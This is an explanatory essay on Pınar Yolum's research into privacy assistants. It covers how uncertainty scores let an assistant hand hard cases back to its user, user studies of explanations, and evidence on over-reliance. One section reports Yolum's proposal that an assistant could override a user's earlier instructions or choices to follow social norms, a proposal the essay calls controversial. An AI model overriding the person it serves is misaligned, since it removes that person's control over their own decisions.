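# Pınar Yolum on explainability and human oversight in privacy agents

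## Yolum's argument for assistants that admit doubt and give reasons

A privacy assistant is software that represents one person and recommends or makes decisions about sharing that person's information. Pınar Yolum, Professor of Trustworthy AI at Utrecht University since May 2023, has designed a series of such assistants with students and colleagues. She has studied trust since her 2003 doctorate, listed in Utrecht University's *Prof. dr. P. Yolum Birbil*, which dealt with how authority and trust emerge in networks of software agents.

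In her inaugural lecture, *Daring to Trust AI* (2 July 2024), Yolum describes the assistant as a phone app or browser plugin. When someone is about to post a picture on Instagram, the assistant analyses the possible consequences and warns them if it predicts a breach of privacy. It can also learn what its user regards as private, recommend a decision about a new picture, and explain its recommendation in words or images. These assistants are research designs. In the University of Edinburgh's *Nadin Kökciyan and collaborator propose personal privacy assistants* (2022), Yolum's co-author Kökciyan named real-world deployment as the next step.

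### Why people might need one

Websites usually rely on consent to protect privacy. A site shows a notice, and the visitor agrees to it or changes the settings. Yolum objects that few people can use these notices as intended, because the notices are full of jargon and visitors, who have no patience for them, often accept everything unread. Kökciyan and Yolum (2022), in *Taking Situation-Based Privacy Decisions*, argue that connected devices make the problem worse. They give the example of a department store with sensors that detect whether anyone is present. The managers want to know when they need fewer staff, and they do not tell customers how long they will keep the data. A customer could form a view about one such sensor, but hardly about every device she passes in a day.

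People are also unsure what they want, so clearer notices would not be enough. When asked, they express strong concern about their privacy, but they disclose more than those statements suggest, which researchers call the privacy paradox. This makes it hard for designers to decide whether an assistant should learn from what users say or from what they do. An early assistant from Yolum's group relied on stated preferences. A user might declare pictures of babies private, which is easy to apply, or pictures that reveal her location, which is harder because a landmark, a companion or a combination of local flowers and tiles may reveal it. Yolum suggests that if what people say is a poor guide to what they do, it may be better to look at what they actually share.

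But an assistant that learned only from what a person shares would repeat the disclosures that conflict with her stated concerns, and Yolum also wants the assistant to narrow the gap between preference and behaviour. In *Uncertainty-aware Personal Assistant for Making Personalized Privacy Decisions* (Aycı, Sensoy and colleagues, 2022), which Yolum co-wrote, the user labels individual pictures private or public. This looks like a sensible compromise, and it requires neither a general rule nor a history of posts.

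Preferences also differ from one person to the next, change over time and depend on the audience. Someone may happily show her friends what she hides from strangers. A fixed label misses much of this variation. Kökciyan and Yolum draw instead on Helen Nissenbaum's contextual integrity (2004), which holds that people keep their privacy as long as information flows in ways appropriate to the context. In the lecture, Yolum gives the example of a doctor, who may ask about a patient's health but probably not about the patient's salary, although both are private. An assistant built on this idea has to work out which context its user is in before it can apply that context's norms.

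### From golden properties to five phrases

Yolum begins the lecture with AI in general, observing that the same techniques cause both excitement and embarrassment. A chatbot writes like a person but gets its sums wrong, and face recognition unlocks phones but works less well for people outside the majority. She considers four possible explanations for these failures. The first is that people sometimes use AI where they should not, which she regards as a political choice, like a town's dependence on cars. The second is that users and developers lack training, although drivers must have a licence. The third is that the data may contain bias, but she thinks this explanation is incomplete, since people meet prejudice every day and do not learn to discriminate from it. Some people plainly do, but her point is that something besides well-balanced examples holds the rest back. She mostly accepts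 the fourth explanation, that the techniques themselves are insufficient because they lack the checks and balances that people apply to their own conduct.

A common response is to list what AI ought to be: accountable, transparent, fair, explainable and ethical. Yolum calls these "golden properties" and finds it unrealistic to demand all of them at once. She argues that people put up with opaque institutions, unethical individuals and an unfair world, yet hold AI to a standard that nothing else meets. This argument is weak, because one can want transparent software without approving of opaque institutions, and a program that decides for millions of people may well deserve the stricter standard. Yolum still proposes to keep parts of these properties, and to ask how a system would have to behave for people to have grounds for trusting it.

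Trust, as she uses the word, is relative; it is not a choice between right and wrong. It requires an action, which mere confidence about outside events does not. And it comes without a guarantee: to trust is to take a risk for the benefit it will bring, hence the "daring" of her title. She expressly rules out blind trust. A person who takes a risk needs some way of telling a good one from a bad one, and Yolum looks for it in what the system can tell the people it works with. A trustworthy system, on her view, should be able to say five things:

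- "I don't know": it assesses the limits of its own competence and stops, where it would otherwise pick an answer more or less arbitrarily.
- "Here is why": it sets out the factors behind a decision in terms that an ordinary user can follow.
- "I got this": it takes the initiative and decides what to consider, in line with the social norms of the situation.
- "Fair enough": it respects other people's choices instead of always pushing for its own benefit, as when someone in a group photograph does not want it online.
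- "With all due respect": it declines an instruction that is inappropriate or could harm the user or others.

An assistant that says "I don't know" or "Here is why" leaves the user in charge and better informed, while one that says "I got this" or "With all due respect" can take the decision away from the user. Yolum would let an assistant follow the norms of a situation over an earlier instruction and, to protect a user's privacy, override choices that are out of line with other people's. In *"I don't know," says the trustworthy algorithm*, Utrecht University's report on the lecture, she grants that acting without being asked is controversial.

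### Passing hard cases to the person

Human oversight means people's ability to understand, steer, correct or stop what an automated system does for them. Yolum wants people to do less of the output review usually associated with the term. She told Utrecht University that people now give tasks to AI and then check the results because it makes mistakes. She would rather assign a task with confidence, knowing that the system will flag its own uncertainty. She likens this to delegating to an employee who has shown reliability and integrity.

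In *AI as a reliable companion*, an undated Utrecht University interview, Yolum blames commercial priorities for the lack of assistants that admit doubt and give reasons. Companies want an answer as fast as possible, she says, so a system without a good answer gives an arbitrary one, and the user never knows when that happens. She expects little help from industry, which funds most of computer science and wants to collect data, and hopes for more public money for this kind of research.

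A privacy assistant can give each answer an uncertainty score from 0 to 1, which is higher when it has less evidence. Conflicting cues can raise the score, as when a picture's outdoor setting suggests "public" but the baby in it suggests "private". So can an unfamiliar subject, such as the first party picture the assistant has to judge. When the uncertainty exceeds a limit set by the user, called the delegation threshold, the assistant hands the decision back to her, which is called delegation. PURE, the photo assistant of Aycı and colleagues, works this way, while PAS, which Kökciyan and Yolum designed for connected devices, delegates when the user's own past decisions conflict.

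Yolum presents this division of labour as an alternative to having humans "superficially" check what the AI has decided. She is criticising a routine in which a person nominally approves every decision without paying attention, as happens with cookie notices. An assistant that referred every decision to its user would recreate the problem it was meant to solve. Kökciyan and Yolum similarly warn that delegating too much to users would make assistants pointless.

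However, cases that are hard for the assistant may be just as hard for its user. Aycı and colleagues note that people are not always certain of their own privacy preferences, and PAS asks the user about the kind of situation in which she has contradicted herself. Her answer may be no more consistent than the software's guess. The best reason to ask her anyway is that the privacy is hers, and a choice she makes after a moment's thought has an authority that a prediction of her choice lacks.

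### When the assistant is sure and wrong

Delegation catches only the mistakes that come with high uncertainty. Nobody checks a mistake made with low uncertainty, because the user has learned to assume that nothing is wrong when the assistant doesn't ask.

Aycı and colleagues give their own constructed example, in which a user called Alice has four pictures and an uncertainty threshold of 0.7. PURE passes the two pictures above the threshold to Alice. It would have labelled one of them correctly and the other incorrectly. It labels the remaining two itself, at uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.5. The first label is correct, but the picture at 0.5 is private and PURE labels it public. The same problem appeared in the authors' tests, where wrong answers had higher uncertainty only "in general". When PURE handed back the most uncertain quarter of the pictures, about one in twenty of the labels it still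 gave was wrong.

The paper offers some partial replies, each of which gives the user something to adjust. She can move the threshold between 0, where she oversees every decision, and 1, where she leaves them all to PURE. A threshold of 0.4 would have brought the mislabelled picture back to Alice, but she would have had to decide three of the four pictures herself. The user can also declare that exposing a private picture is worse than hiding a public one. PURE's training then penalises exposure more heavily, and in a second version of the example PURE labels the same picture correctly. If she adds pictures she has labelled herself, PURE gets three of the four right and asks her only about the other one.

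These versions of the example show how the controls should work, but not how often they do. Even if the assistant makes fewer confident errors, nobody can pick out the ones that remain. A picture mislabelled at an uncertainty of 0.1 would go unflagged under almost any threshold that left the assistant some decisions to make.

A more general answer comes from Yolum's account of trust, in which someone who trusts accepts some mistakes for the sake of the benefit. Yolum claims only that an assistant makes "far fewer" mistakes when it hands back the uncertain cases. That seems right, but it assumes that the user knows roughly how large a risk she is taking, and a user who sees only the uncertain cases learns little about the others. She would find out by carefully checking a few of the confident decisions now and then. Yolum's objection to superficial checking would not apply to this.

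### Whether trusted AI must still explain itself

A user might also notice a confident mistake from the reasons the assistant gives. If the assistant labels a photo "public" and its explanation mentions only trees and sky, a parent will see that it has missed the child. Yolum thinks users can follow the topics of a picture and how these bear on the decision. She does not think they need an account of the program's inner workings, which may be too much to grasp. Sometimes a single influential topic is enough, but other explanations need several minor topics or topics that point in opposite directions. She reports that participants in a user study found such descriptions useful.

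Yet at the end of the lecture, Yolum asks whether AI that people already trust would still need to be explainable, and whether people might have to trust AI before they accept any explanation from it. She leaves both questions to her group's future research.

Whether an assistant should keep explaining itself once people trust it depends on what the explanations are for. If they are only meant to win trust, they are no longer needed, much as an employer stops asking a proven employee to justify each step. But if they are meant to expose mistakes, they matter most after people trust the assistant, because by then users have stopped checking its work. An assistant can be confident and wrong, which favours keeping the explanations. That possibility also casts some doubt on the idea that trust must come first, since an explanation that people accept because they already trust the system is a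 weak safeguard against its errors.

### The programme in 2025

Yolum restated her case in a keynote, *Operationalizing Trust for Human-AI Collaboration*, in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 10 October 2025, but her objection to the golden properties had changed. She writes in the abstract that accountability, transparency and fairness are important but do not specify how AI should behave towards people. This is a better objection than the one in the lecture, which was that the principles are too demanding, and it explains why she turns to concrete behaviour.

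The abstract replaces the five phrases with empathy, self-reflection and social awareness, skills that people usually associate with humans. Self-reflection is close to "I don't know", and empathy to "Fair enough". Yolum adds that researchers must find ways to represent, measure and evaluate these skills in computational models, which would let outsiders test them. She still uses privacy as her example domain. She now describes assistants that reason about norms, contexts and values to help people make informed choices, a milder role than the previous year's override. For a 2026 talk at the COIN workshop, she proposed consent as the unifying concept for responsible autonomy and said that little formal work exists on its dynamics.

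## Tests on labelled data of when an assistant should ask its user

Researchers can use cases that people have already labelled to check whether an assistant asks at the right moments, without recruiting any users. They let the assistant label the same cases, set aside those it would hand back to the user, and calculate the share of the rest that it labels correctly, called its retained accuracy. If retained accuracy rises as the assistant delegates more, its uncertainty score identifies cases where mistakes are likely. Yolum and her colleagues have tested PURE, the photo assistant, and PAS, the assistant for connected devices, in this way.

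### How PURE calculates uncertainty

If an ordinary image classifier gives "private" a probability of 0.5, nobody can tell whether it found strong cues for both labels or no cues at all. PURE uses evidential deep learning to distinguish these cases. Its neural network outputs two numbers, the evidence for "private" and the evidence for "public". Adding 1 to each gives alpha and beta, the parameters of a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible probability of "private" is. With no evidence, alpha and beta are both 1, and every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible.

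PURE then translates these numbers into subjective logic, a calculus that splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which sum to 1. For the opinion that an image is private:

- belief = (alpha − 1) / (alpha + beta)
- disbelief = (beta − 1) / (alpha + beta)
- uncertainty = 2 / (alpha + beta)

The estimated probability of "private" is alpha / (alpha + beta), and PURE chooses the likelier label unless the uncertainty exceeds the delegation threshold. Aycı and colleagues use 0.7 as a working threshold. At that setting, PURE delegates whenever the two amounts of evidence add up to less than about 0.86. Three invented images show what follows:

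| Evidence for "private" | Evidence for "public" | Estimated probability of "private" | Uncertainty | What PURE does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.2 | Labels the image private |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.8 | Delegates |
| 20 | 20 | 0.50 | about 0.05 | Decides, although the evidence is balanced |

The last row is a problem because the uncertainty formula depends only on the total amount of evidence. A picture with strong cues for both labels can therefore get a very low uncertainty score, and PURE would then choose a label almost at random without asking the user.

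The delegation rule does nothing to prevent this, so the training has to. For every training image, the training penalises the network for evidence for the wrong label, however much evidence it has for the right one. To calculate the penalty, the method removes the evidence for the correct label, then uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far the remaining probability distribution is from the flat one that represents no evidence. The penalty is zero if there is no misleading evidence.

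Suppose that the image with 20 units of evidence on each side is really private. Under this formula, the penalty is about 2.09 for its 20 units of "public" evidence, compared with about 0.02 for the 0.2 units in the row above. The paper's squared-error loss is about 0.51 for the 20-against-20 image and 0.60 for the one with hardly any evidence, so without the penalty, training could push the network the wrong way, towards piling up balanced evidence. With the penalty at full strength, the totals are about 2.60 and 0.62. When similar training pictures carry different labels, the network can't predict which evidence will turn out to be misleading. It then minimises its loss by producing little evidence for either label, which raises the uncertainty.

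This design is sensible, but it works only through the training images. A new photo that differs from them could still produce a lot of evidence on both sides. An extra rule that delegates whenever the estimated probability is close to 0.5 would catch such a photo directly. The entropy of the estimated probability could be used for this. Aycı and colleagues use it to compare PURE with other methods, but PURE's own delegation rule relies on the evidence total.

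### What happens when PURE hands photos back

The test used PicAlert, a collection of Flickr photos from four months in 2010 that 81 people, aged 10 to 59, labelled private or public. The researchers took a balanced subset of 32,000 photos, trained PURE on 27,000 and tested it on the other 5,000.

Outside viewers labelled the photos. They could recognise a child or a bedroom, but they could not know whether the owner minded showing the picture. They also disagreed about 17% of the photos. Aycı and colleagues counted a photo as private if even one viewer had called it private. An answer is therefore accurate in this test if it matches the judgement of the most cautious viewer, which may differ from what the owner wants.

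One person could hardly have labelled enough images to replace the strangers' judgements. PURE's accuracy was 0.79 when it was trained on 10% of the training data, or about 2,700 images. With 1%, its accuracy was 0.55, little better than guessing on a balanced set, and it recognised only 11% of the private images.

With the full training set, Aycı and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.89 when PURE labelled every image. They then removed the most uncertain images in steps. The first two columns below give their results, and the other two are calculated from them.

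| Share delegated | Retained accuracy | Delegated images that PURE would have mislabelled | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.89 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.92 | 38% | 35% |
| 25% | 0.95 | 29% | 66% |
| 50% | 0.97 | 19% | 86% |

Out of 100 images, PURE mislabels 11 if it decides them all. If it hands back the ten most uncertain, it mislabels 8% of the remaining 90, which is 7.2 images. The other 3.8 errors must have been among the ten, which gives the 38%. Because the published accuracies have only two decimals, the true share could be between about 28% and 48%. The 29% for the most uncertain quarter is more precise, with a range of roughly 25% to 33%.

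The uncertainty score does find errors, which are more than three times as common in the most uncertain tenth of images as they are overall (11%). Even so, PURE would have labelled most of the delegated images correctly. The 2023 version of the paper concludes that PURE would have erred on most of the content it flags as uncertain, but its own figures rule this out.

A user may still find it worthwhile to answer ten questions to prevent nearly four mistakes, especially if the mistakes would have exposed private photos. Further questions prevent fewer mistakes. Between the 25% and 50% marks, PURE would have got only about 9% of the additional images wrong, which is slightly below its overall error rate.

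Delegation also reduces PURE's errors on private photos, though it remains less accurate on them than on public ones. When PURE decides every image, it labels 13% of the private ones public. Among the private images it still decides, this falls to 8% when it hands a quarter of the images back to the user and 5% when it hands back half.

A user can't easily tell from the threshold how many questions she will get. PURE decided 69% of the test images at a threshold of 0.8 and 57% at 0.4. The share at the working threshold of 0.7 must fall in between, so PURE would ask about at least three photos in ten. Someone who chose 0.7 to hear only about rare, difficult cases would probably be annoyed.

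### PURE and Deep Ensemble

Other methods can estimate when a classifier is likely to be wrong. Deep Ensemble trains several networks, five in this test, and averages their predictions. Aycı and colleagues compared it with PURE using the same entropy threshold for both. At a threshold of 0.4, PURE correctly classified 97.8% of the images it kept, and Deep Ensemble about 93%.

However, PURE had decided only 48% of the images itself, and Deep Ensemble 88%. An assistant that hands back half of its work should do better on the rest. The paper also compares the methods at equal delegation rates, which is fairer. In that comparison, PURE does better on both private and public images only when more than 70% of decisions go back to the user, which few people would want. At a more tolerable rate, the two seem about equal. Deep Ensemble reached 93% by handing back 12% of the images, and PURE reached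 92% by handing back 10%.

Aycı and colleagues also argue that PURE is more flexible, because Deep Ensemble still classifies 82% of the images itself at an entropy threshold of 0.1. This argument is weak because a designer could rank the images by entropy and send back whatever share the user prefers, as Aycı and colleagues do in their comparison at equal rates.

PURE has a clearer advantage over a standard network and over Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network and averages several predictions. Both became worse at classifying private images when the researchers kept only the 20% of images with the lowest entropy, so some of their most confident answers labelled private photos as public. PURE did not get worse in this test, and it needs only one network, while Deep Ensemble needed five.

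### How PAS uses past choices

PAS learns from decisions to allow or refuse data collection. A person rarely meets the same sensor twice, so Kökciyan and Yolum designed it to group similar situations into contexts and form an opinion about each one. In their test, a clustering program sorted 366 written scenarios into four groups. Broadly, one covers non-personal data, such as room temperature, and another covers sensitive data used to identify people, such as faces. In the third, people know how they will benefit from the data collection. The fourth covers unspecified data collection.

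PAS counts how often the user has allowed and refused collection in each context. It converts the counts into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, as PURE does with its evidence, but uses a different formula that takes account of how evenly the choices split. In one worked example, 48 choices that split 44 to 4 leave an uncertainty of 0.20. A more even split of 70 to 80 leaves about the same uncertainty, 0.21, even though it comes from 150 choices.

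When a new situation arises, a classifier scores how strongly it belongs to each context, and the scores add up to 1. A context that scores above 0.5 is dominant, and PAS compares belief with disbelief in that context. If the difference is smaller than a conflict threshold, PAS asks the user. Raising this threshold produces more questions, whereas raising PURE's produces fewer. With twenty past choices on each side, PAS would always ask, so it catches the kind of balanced case that PURE's formula misses.

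In all other cases PAS decides by itself. For each context, it estimates how likely the user is to agree by adding part of the uncertainty to the belief. It then weights these estimates by the classifier's scores and allows the collection if the result is above 0.5.

Kökciyan and Yolum work through two examples with a conflict threshold of 0.4. In the department store with presence sensors, the context scores are 0.40 for non-personal data, 0.36 for unspecified collection, 0.16 for known benefits and 0.08 for identification. No context is dominant, so PAS does not ask. It calculates 0.56 for participant p3 and allows the collection, and it calculates 0.45 for participant p6 and refuses. Both decisions match what the participants had said. If PAS had considered only the highest-scoring context, it would have wrongly allowed the collection for p6, who mostly accepts non-personal sensing but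 often refuses in the other contexts.

The second example is a library whose cameras record everything. The library doesn't say what the video is for or how long it will keep it. Unspecified collection now scores 0.89 and is dominant. For p3, belief is 0.37 and disbelief is 0.42, so PAS asks, and p3 refuses, as PAS would have done without asking. For p6, belief is 0.26 and disbelief is 0.54, which is still within the threshold, so PAS asks again. p6 allows the recording, which PAS would have wrongly refused without asking.

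The department store case also shows a gap in the rule. PAS checks for conflict only inside a dominant context, so it may not ask about a near tie when a situation falls between contexts. The results here, 0.56 and 0.45, are both close to the cut-off of 0.5, yet PAS asks neither participant.

### Results for 25 people

The test covered 25 participants in an earlier survey, each of whom had judged 14 scenarios. Kökciyan and Yolum needed those 14 judgements to check PAS's answers, so PAS had no history to learn from. For each participant, they therefore used 250 experiences from people in other surveys who had similar scores on a privacy-concern questionnaire. They acknowledge that this probably lowered the accuracy. It also means that the 70-to-80 split for p3 reflects disagreement among similar people rather than one person's inconsistency.

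The researchers divided the participants by how many of the scenarios they would share data in. These are the average results at a conflict threshold of 0.4, with the last column again calculated from the others:

| Share of scenarios allowed | People | Accuracy without asking | Questions, out of 14 | Accuracy with the user's answers | Delegated cases that PAS would have got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
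| Over 66% | 5 | 0.41 | 4.8 | 0.68 | 79% |
| 33% to 66% | 16 | 0.57 | 4.3 | 0.74 | 55% |
| Under 33% | 4 | 0.83 | 4.5 | 0.89 | 19% |

Accuracy rises in every group, which is almost inevitable because the test counts every answer from the user as correct. PAS would also have improved if it had picked the same number of questions at random, reaching about 0.61, 0.70 and 0.88 for the three groups. Choosing questions by conflict therefore added about 0.07 for the most open group, 0.04 for the middle group and almost nothing for the most private one.

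The last column leads to the same conclusion. Without asking, PAS is wrong in 59% of cases for the most open group, 43% for the middle group and 17% for the most private group. Among the cases it delegates to the user, those rates are 79%, 55% and 19%. The rate for the most private group is barely above its base rate, and the group's four people were asked 18 questions, of which about three prevented a mistake. Kökciyan and Yolum say that PAS mostly consults users about cases it would get wrong, which is true for the first two groups but not the third.

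PAS can be compared with PURE on retained accuracy, which leaves out the user's answers. PAS's retained accuracy rose from 0.41 to about 0.51 in the most open group, from 0.57 to 0.62 in the middle group, and from 0.83 to 0.84 in the most private group. These gains are small given that PAS handed almost a third of the decisions back to the user. PURE's retained accuracy rose from 0.89 to 0.95 when it handed back a quarter, although it had far more data to learn from.

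Members of the most open group allow more than 66% of the scenarios, so a program that always answered yes would score above 0.66 without asking anything. PAS needs nearly five questions per person to reach 0.68. Kökciyan and Yolum explain that the cut-off of 0.5 is too strict for these users and suggest lowering it. If they are right, many of the mistakes that delegation caught in this group came from a badly chosen cut-off and had little to do with ambiguity.

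### Language models and ambiguous cases

An assistant could also use a general language model, but studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that such models often guess where they should ask. Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, found that models filled gaps in a scenario with plausible assumptions, for instance that a workplace chat was secure enough for a client's insurance details. The prompt's wording also mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet approved 75% of the acceptable disclosures in one dataset, but only 33% when the prompt mentioned privacy norms. Letting the model decline to decide may not help much. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, showed GPT-5 sixty of a person's own survey answers about smart-home data and let it reply "undetermined" to new requests, which it did for only 79 of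 5,000. They also built a system that decides only when earlier answers imply a verdict, as when someone who would give a bank her full social security number is asked for part of it. This system handed back 1,190 requests. The scores in the paper imply that GPT-5, when it had to choose, got about 27% of those wrong and 8% of the others. This is close to PURE's result at a similar delegation rate, and here the correct answers came from the people whose preferences were at stake. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports a similar problem with general questions, in that models can recognise ambiguity but rarely ask for clarification. Some models instead flag too much as unknown. In *ContextLens* (2026), which tests legal compliance, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed an average of more than seven unknown factors per case under the EU's data protection law, and an assistant that asked about all of them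 would soon exhaust its user's patience.

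## A user study of explanations for privacy advice

PURE can flag a photo as uncertain for its user, but it gives no reasons for the labels it chooses itself. Yolum's group built a second photo assistant, PEAK, to supply such reasons, an attempt at what her lecture calls "Here is why". In *PEAK*, Aycı, Özgür and colleagues (2023) explain how the assistant works and report what 45 people thought of its explanations.

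### How PEAK sorts photos into topics

In *Can We Explain Privacy?* (2023), Aycı, Özgür and colleagues explain why an image is labelled private or public by using topics, which are groups of related image tags such as Child or Nature. They argue that highlighting a single region of the image is rarely enough to explain its label. For example, a photo of a child at home with her parents may be private, while a photo of the same child on stage at school may be public, so highlighting the child explains neither label.

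PEAK learns from the same PicAlert photos as PURE, in five steps:

1. Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, gives each photo 20 tags, such as "tree" or "baby".
2. PEAK builds a table, X, with a row for each photo and a column for each tag. An entry is high if the photo has the tag and few other photos do. Non-negative matrix factorization then approximates X as the product of two smaller tables, W and H. W holds the strength of each topic in each photo, and H holds the strength of each tag in each topic. The method starts with random numbers and adjusts them to make the difference between X and W × H as small as possible.
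3. The authors name the resulting 20 topics by hand. The topic whose strongest tags are "tree", "park" and "wood" became Nature.
4. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, learns to predict "private" or "public" from the topics.
5. A method called SHAP calculates how much each topic contributed to the prediction.

The forest labels 88% of the 5,000 test photos correctly, compared with 89% for PURE. It misses slightly fewer private photos, 10% compared with PURE's 13%. Reducing a photo to 20 topics therefore barely reduces accuracy.

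It is less clear whether the topics make sense to people. Aycı and colleagues preferred 20 topics to 10 because tags within a topic were more alike (average similarity of 0.20 against 0.18) and tags from different topics were less alike (0.43 against 0.48). Taken literally, these figures mean tags from different topics resemble each other more than tags from the same topic do. The two averages may have been calculated differently, but they are poor evidence that the topics are coherent. The forest's accuracy doesn't show that the topics make sense to people either, since a forest can predict well from a topic that no person would recognise.

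SHAP builds on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a reward among players who earned it together. Suppose a forest puts the probability of "private" at 0.5 given no information about a photo, 0.7 given only Child, 0.6 given only Room, and 0.9 given both. Child adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes after Room, so its contribution is the average, 0.25. Room adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes after Child, so its contribution is 0.15. The two contributions add up to 0.4, the difference between 0.5 and 0.9. With 20 topics there are too many possible orders to try, so PEAK uses TreeExplainer, a version of SHAP that uses the structure of decision trees.

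### From contributions to a sentence

PEAK first drops the topics that the photo does not contain. It then divides the size of each remaining contribution by the total size of them all, ignoring plus and minus signs, to get each topic's share. The shares determine the explanation category, which PEAK looks for in this order:

- **Dominant:** one topic has a share of at least 0.7.
- **Opposing:** at least one topic that favours "private" and at least one that favours "public" have shares of 0.2 or more.
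- **Collaborative:** the topics that favour one label have shares that add up to at least 0.8.
- **Weak:** the photo fits none of the other categories.

Take a photo of a child in a school concert, with these invented contributions:

| Topic | Contribution to "private" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| Child | +0.12 | 0.30 |
| People | +0.04 | 0.10 |
| Design | −0.04 | 0.10 |

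The contributions add up to −0.08. If the absent topics cancel out, the probability of "private" is 0.42, and the forest labels the photo public. No topic reaches 0.7, so the photo is not Dominant. Performance and Child both pass 0.2, the first toward public and the second toward private, so the photo is Opposing. PEAK's explanation includes only these two topics and leaves out People and Design. PEAK draws a circle for each topic, containing the tags that link the topic to the photo, and fills in a sentence template. Slightly shortened, the sentence reads: although the image is related to Child, which signals private, it is also related to Performance and is therefore public.

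Aycı and colleagues show only a few topics because a list of every contribution would confuse people without technical knowledge. Absent topics are especially awkward to explain. The forest's prediction may shift towards "private" partly because a photo does not show the outdoors, but few users would find that reason helpful.

These omissions can be large. In her doctoral thesis, *Towards Trustworthy Personal Assistants for Privacy*, Aycı (2023) gives an example photo for which SHAP starts from 0.5 and ends at 0.875, an increase of 0.375. By PEAK's rules this photo is Collaborative, and its user would read that the label follows from the three topics in the photo. Those topics did favour the label, but they contributed only 0.14 (0.09, 0.03 and 0.02). The other 0.235, nearly two-thirds of the increase, came from topics that the photo lacks.

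The order of the tests can also hide relevant information. Suppose Nature has a share of 0.72 in a photo and favours "public", while Child has 0.28 and favours "private". PEAK checks for Dominant first, so it mentions only Nature. A parent would reasonably conclude that the assistant had missed the child, even though Child made up more than a quarter of the total. This mistake might still usefully lead her to look at the photo again.

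### Ratings from 45 people

After a pilot with five people, 57 people answered the online survey. Each saw 16 images with explanations, in random order, and rated three statements about each explanation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two of the explanations were deliberately irrelevant, to check whether people were paying attention. Aycı and colleagues excluded the 12 respondents who failed these checks.

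The remaining 45 gave average ratings of 3.88 for sufficient detail, 3.62 for satisfaction and 3.80 for understanding why the image had its label. Since 3 is neutral and 4 means "somewhat agree", these ratings are favourable but fairly mild. Opinions varied most on understanding. Over 40% of the answers were "strongly agree", but more people strongly disagreed with this statement than with the other two.

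Participants rated explanations lower for private images than for public ones. They strongly agreed that the explanation was understandable in more than half of their answers about public images, compared with about 30% for private ones. Understanding scores also fell to 3.47 for Opposing explanations, and satisfaction scores to 3.27 for Weak ones. The authors suggest that private images are harder to explain because privacy is subjective. The explanations may also contain too little information. Aycı and colleagues report in their article that the topic Performance, for example, is associated with 35% of private images and 30% of public ones, so naming such a topic does little to explain why a particular photo should stay private.

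This weakness matters because private and Opposing photos are more common among those for which PURE's predictions are uncertain. In the training data, 66% of the uncertain photos are private, compared with 50% of all photos, and 25% are Opposing, compared with 15%. Users are therefore likely to get the less convincing explanations for the photos on which they most need advice.

The study had only 45 participants, of whom 40 were under 35 and 34 had a university degree, although the paper describes the group as well balanced. Aycı acknowledges in the thesis that eight private images may be too few to capture people's views.

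About one person in five failed to deal properly with explanations that had nothing to do with the picture. Excluding them as inattentive is normal practice, but it removed an informative group. Some were probably rushing through the survey, but people also rush through privacy decisions, and an assistant in daily use can't exclude those who do.

The study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether a label alone or a highlighted region would have scored just as well. Participants also judged other people's photographs, and it is easier to see why a stranger's photo of a child might be private than to decide whether to post one's own.

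Most importantly, the study did not test whether explanations help people catch a wrong recommendation. Someone may understand why PEAK chose a label and still be worse off for following it. A persuasive explanation of a wrong label would also get high ratings. A better test would include some wrong labels, show one group the labels alone and another the labels with explanations, and count how many wrong labels each group rejects.

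### Explanations and over-reliance

Researchers have run many such tests outside privacy, with discouraging results. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks, the kind of task PEAK performs. Across 7,706 participants, people who received AI advice with explanations did only slightly better than people who received the advice alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the real benefit may be even smaller.

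The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured the effects of explanations separately for correct and wrong advice. An overall average can hide opposite effects on the two. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. If explanations had helped people tell good advice from bad, both figures should have risen. Instead, people seem to have followed advice more often overall, which improves the overall score whenever most of the advice is correct.

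Written reasons can also make people more compliant without improving their decisions. In a field experiment reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a social innovation competition. Some worked alone, some saw AI recommendations, and some saw recommendations with a written rationale. Lane and colleagues found that both kinds of AI help improved on unaided screening, but the rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the AI without improving their decisions further. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press report on the experiment, the rationales also made evaluators less likely to challenge wrong advice.

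PEAK may have an advantage over these systems. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, describes evidence that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. The user can check PEAK's topics at a glance because she has the photo in front of her and knows who is in it. But she can check only whether PEAK has described the photo well. If it correctly finds a child and a stage and concludes that the photo is public, she can't tell from the topics whether she would regret posting it.

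We can't fairly conclude from evaluations of innovations that PEAK's explanations make people careless about their photos. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* (2026), a review of recent studies, argues that research on reliance largely overlooks realistic decisions. Still, the evidence gives no reason to assume that explanations people like will also protect them from mistakes. This weakens the case for continuing to provide explanations once people trust an assistant.

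### Using explanations to ask fewer questions

Aycı and colleagues found another use for PEAK's explanations. With a delegation threshold of 0.7, PURE on its own decides 66% of the test photos and hands the other 34% (1,695 photos) to the user. In the combined system, these uncertain photos go to PEAK first, and PURE accepts PEAK's label for some of them and passes the rest to the user.

PURE does not use the topics or the sentence for this. It needs only the explanation category and the label, because PEAK is more reliable for some combinations than for others. The authors accept a combination if PEAK's accuracy on the training photos is above 85% and differs by less than five percentage points between all photos and the uncertain ones:

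| Category and label | Accuracy on all photos | Accuracy on uncertain photos | PURE accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant, private | 88% | 86% | Yes |
| Dominant, public | 86% | 54% | No |
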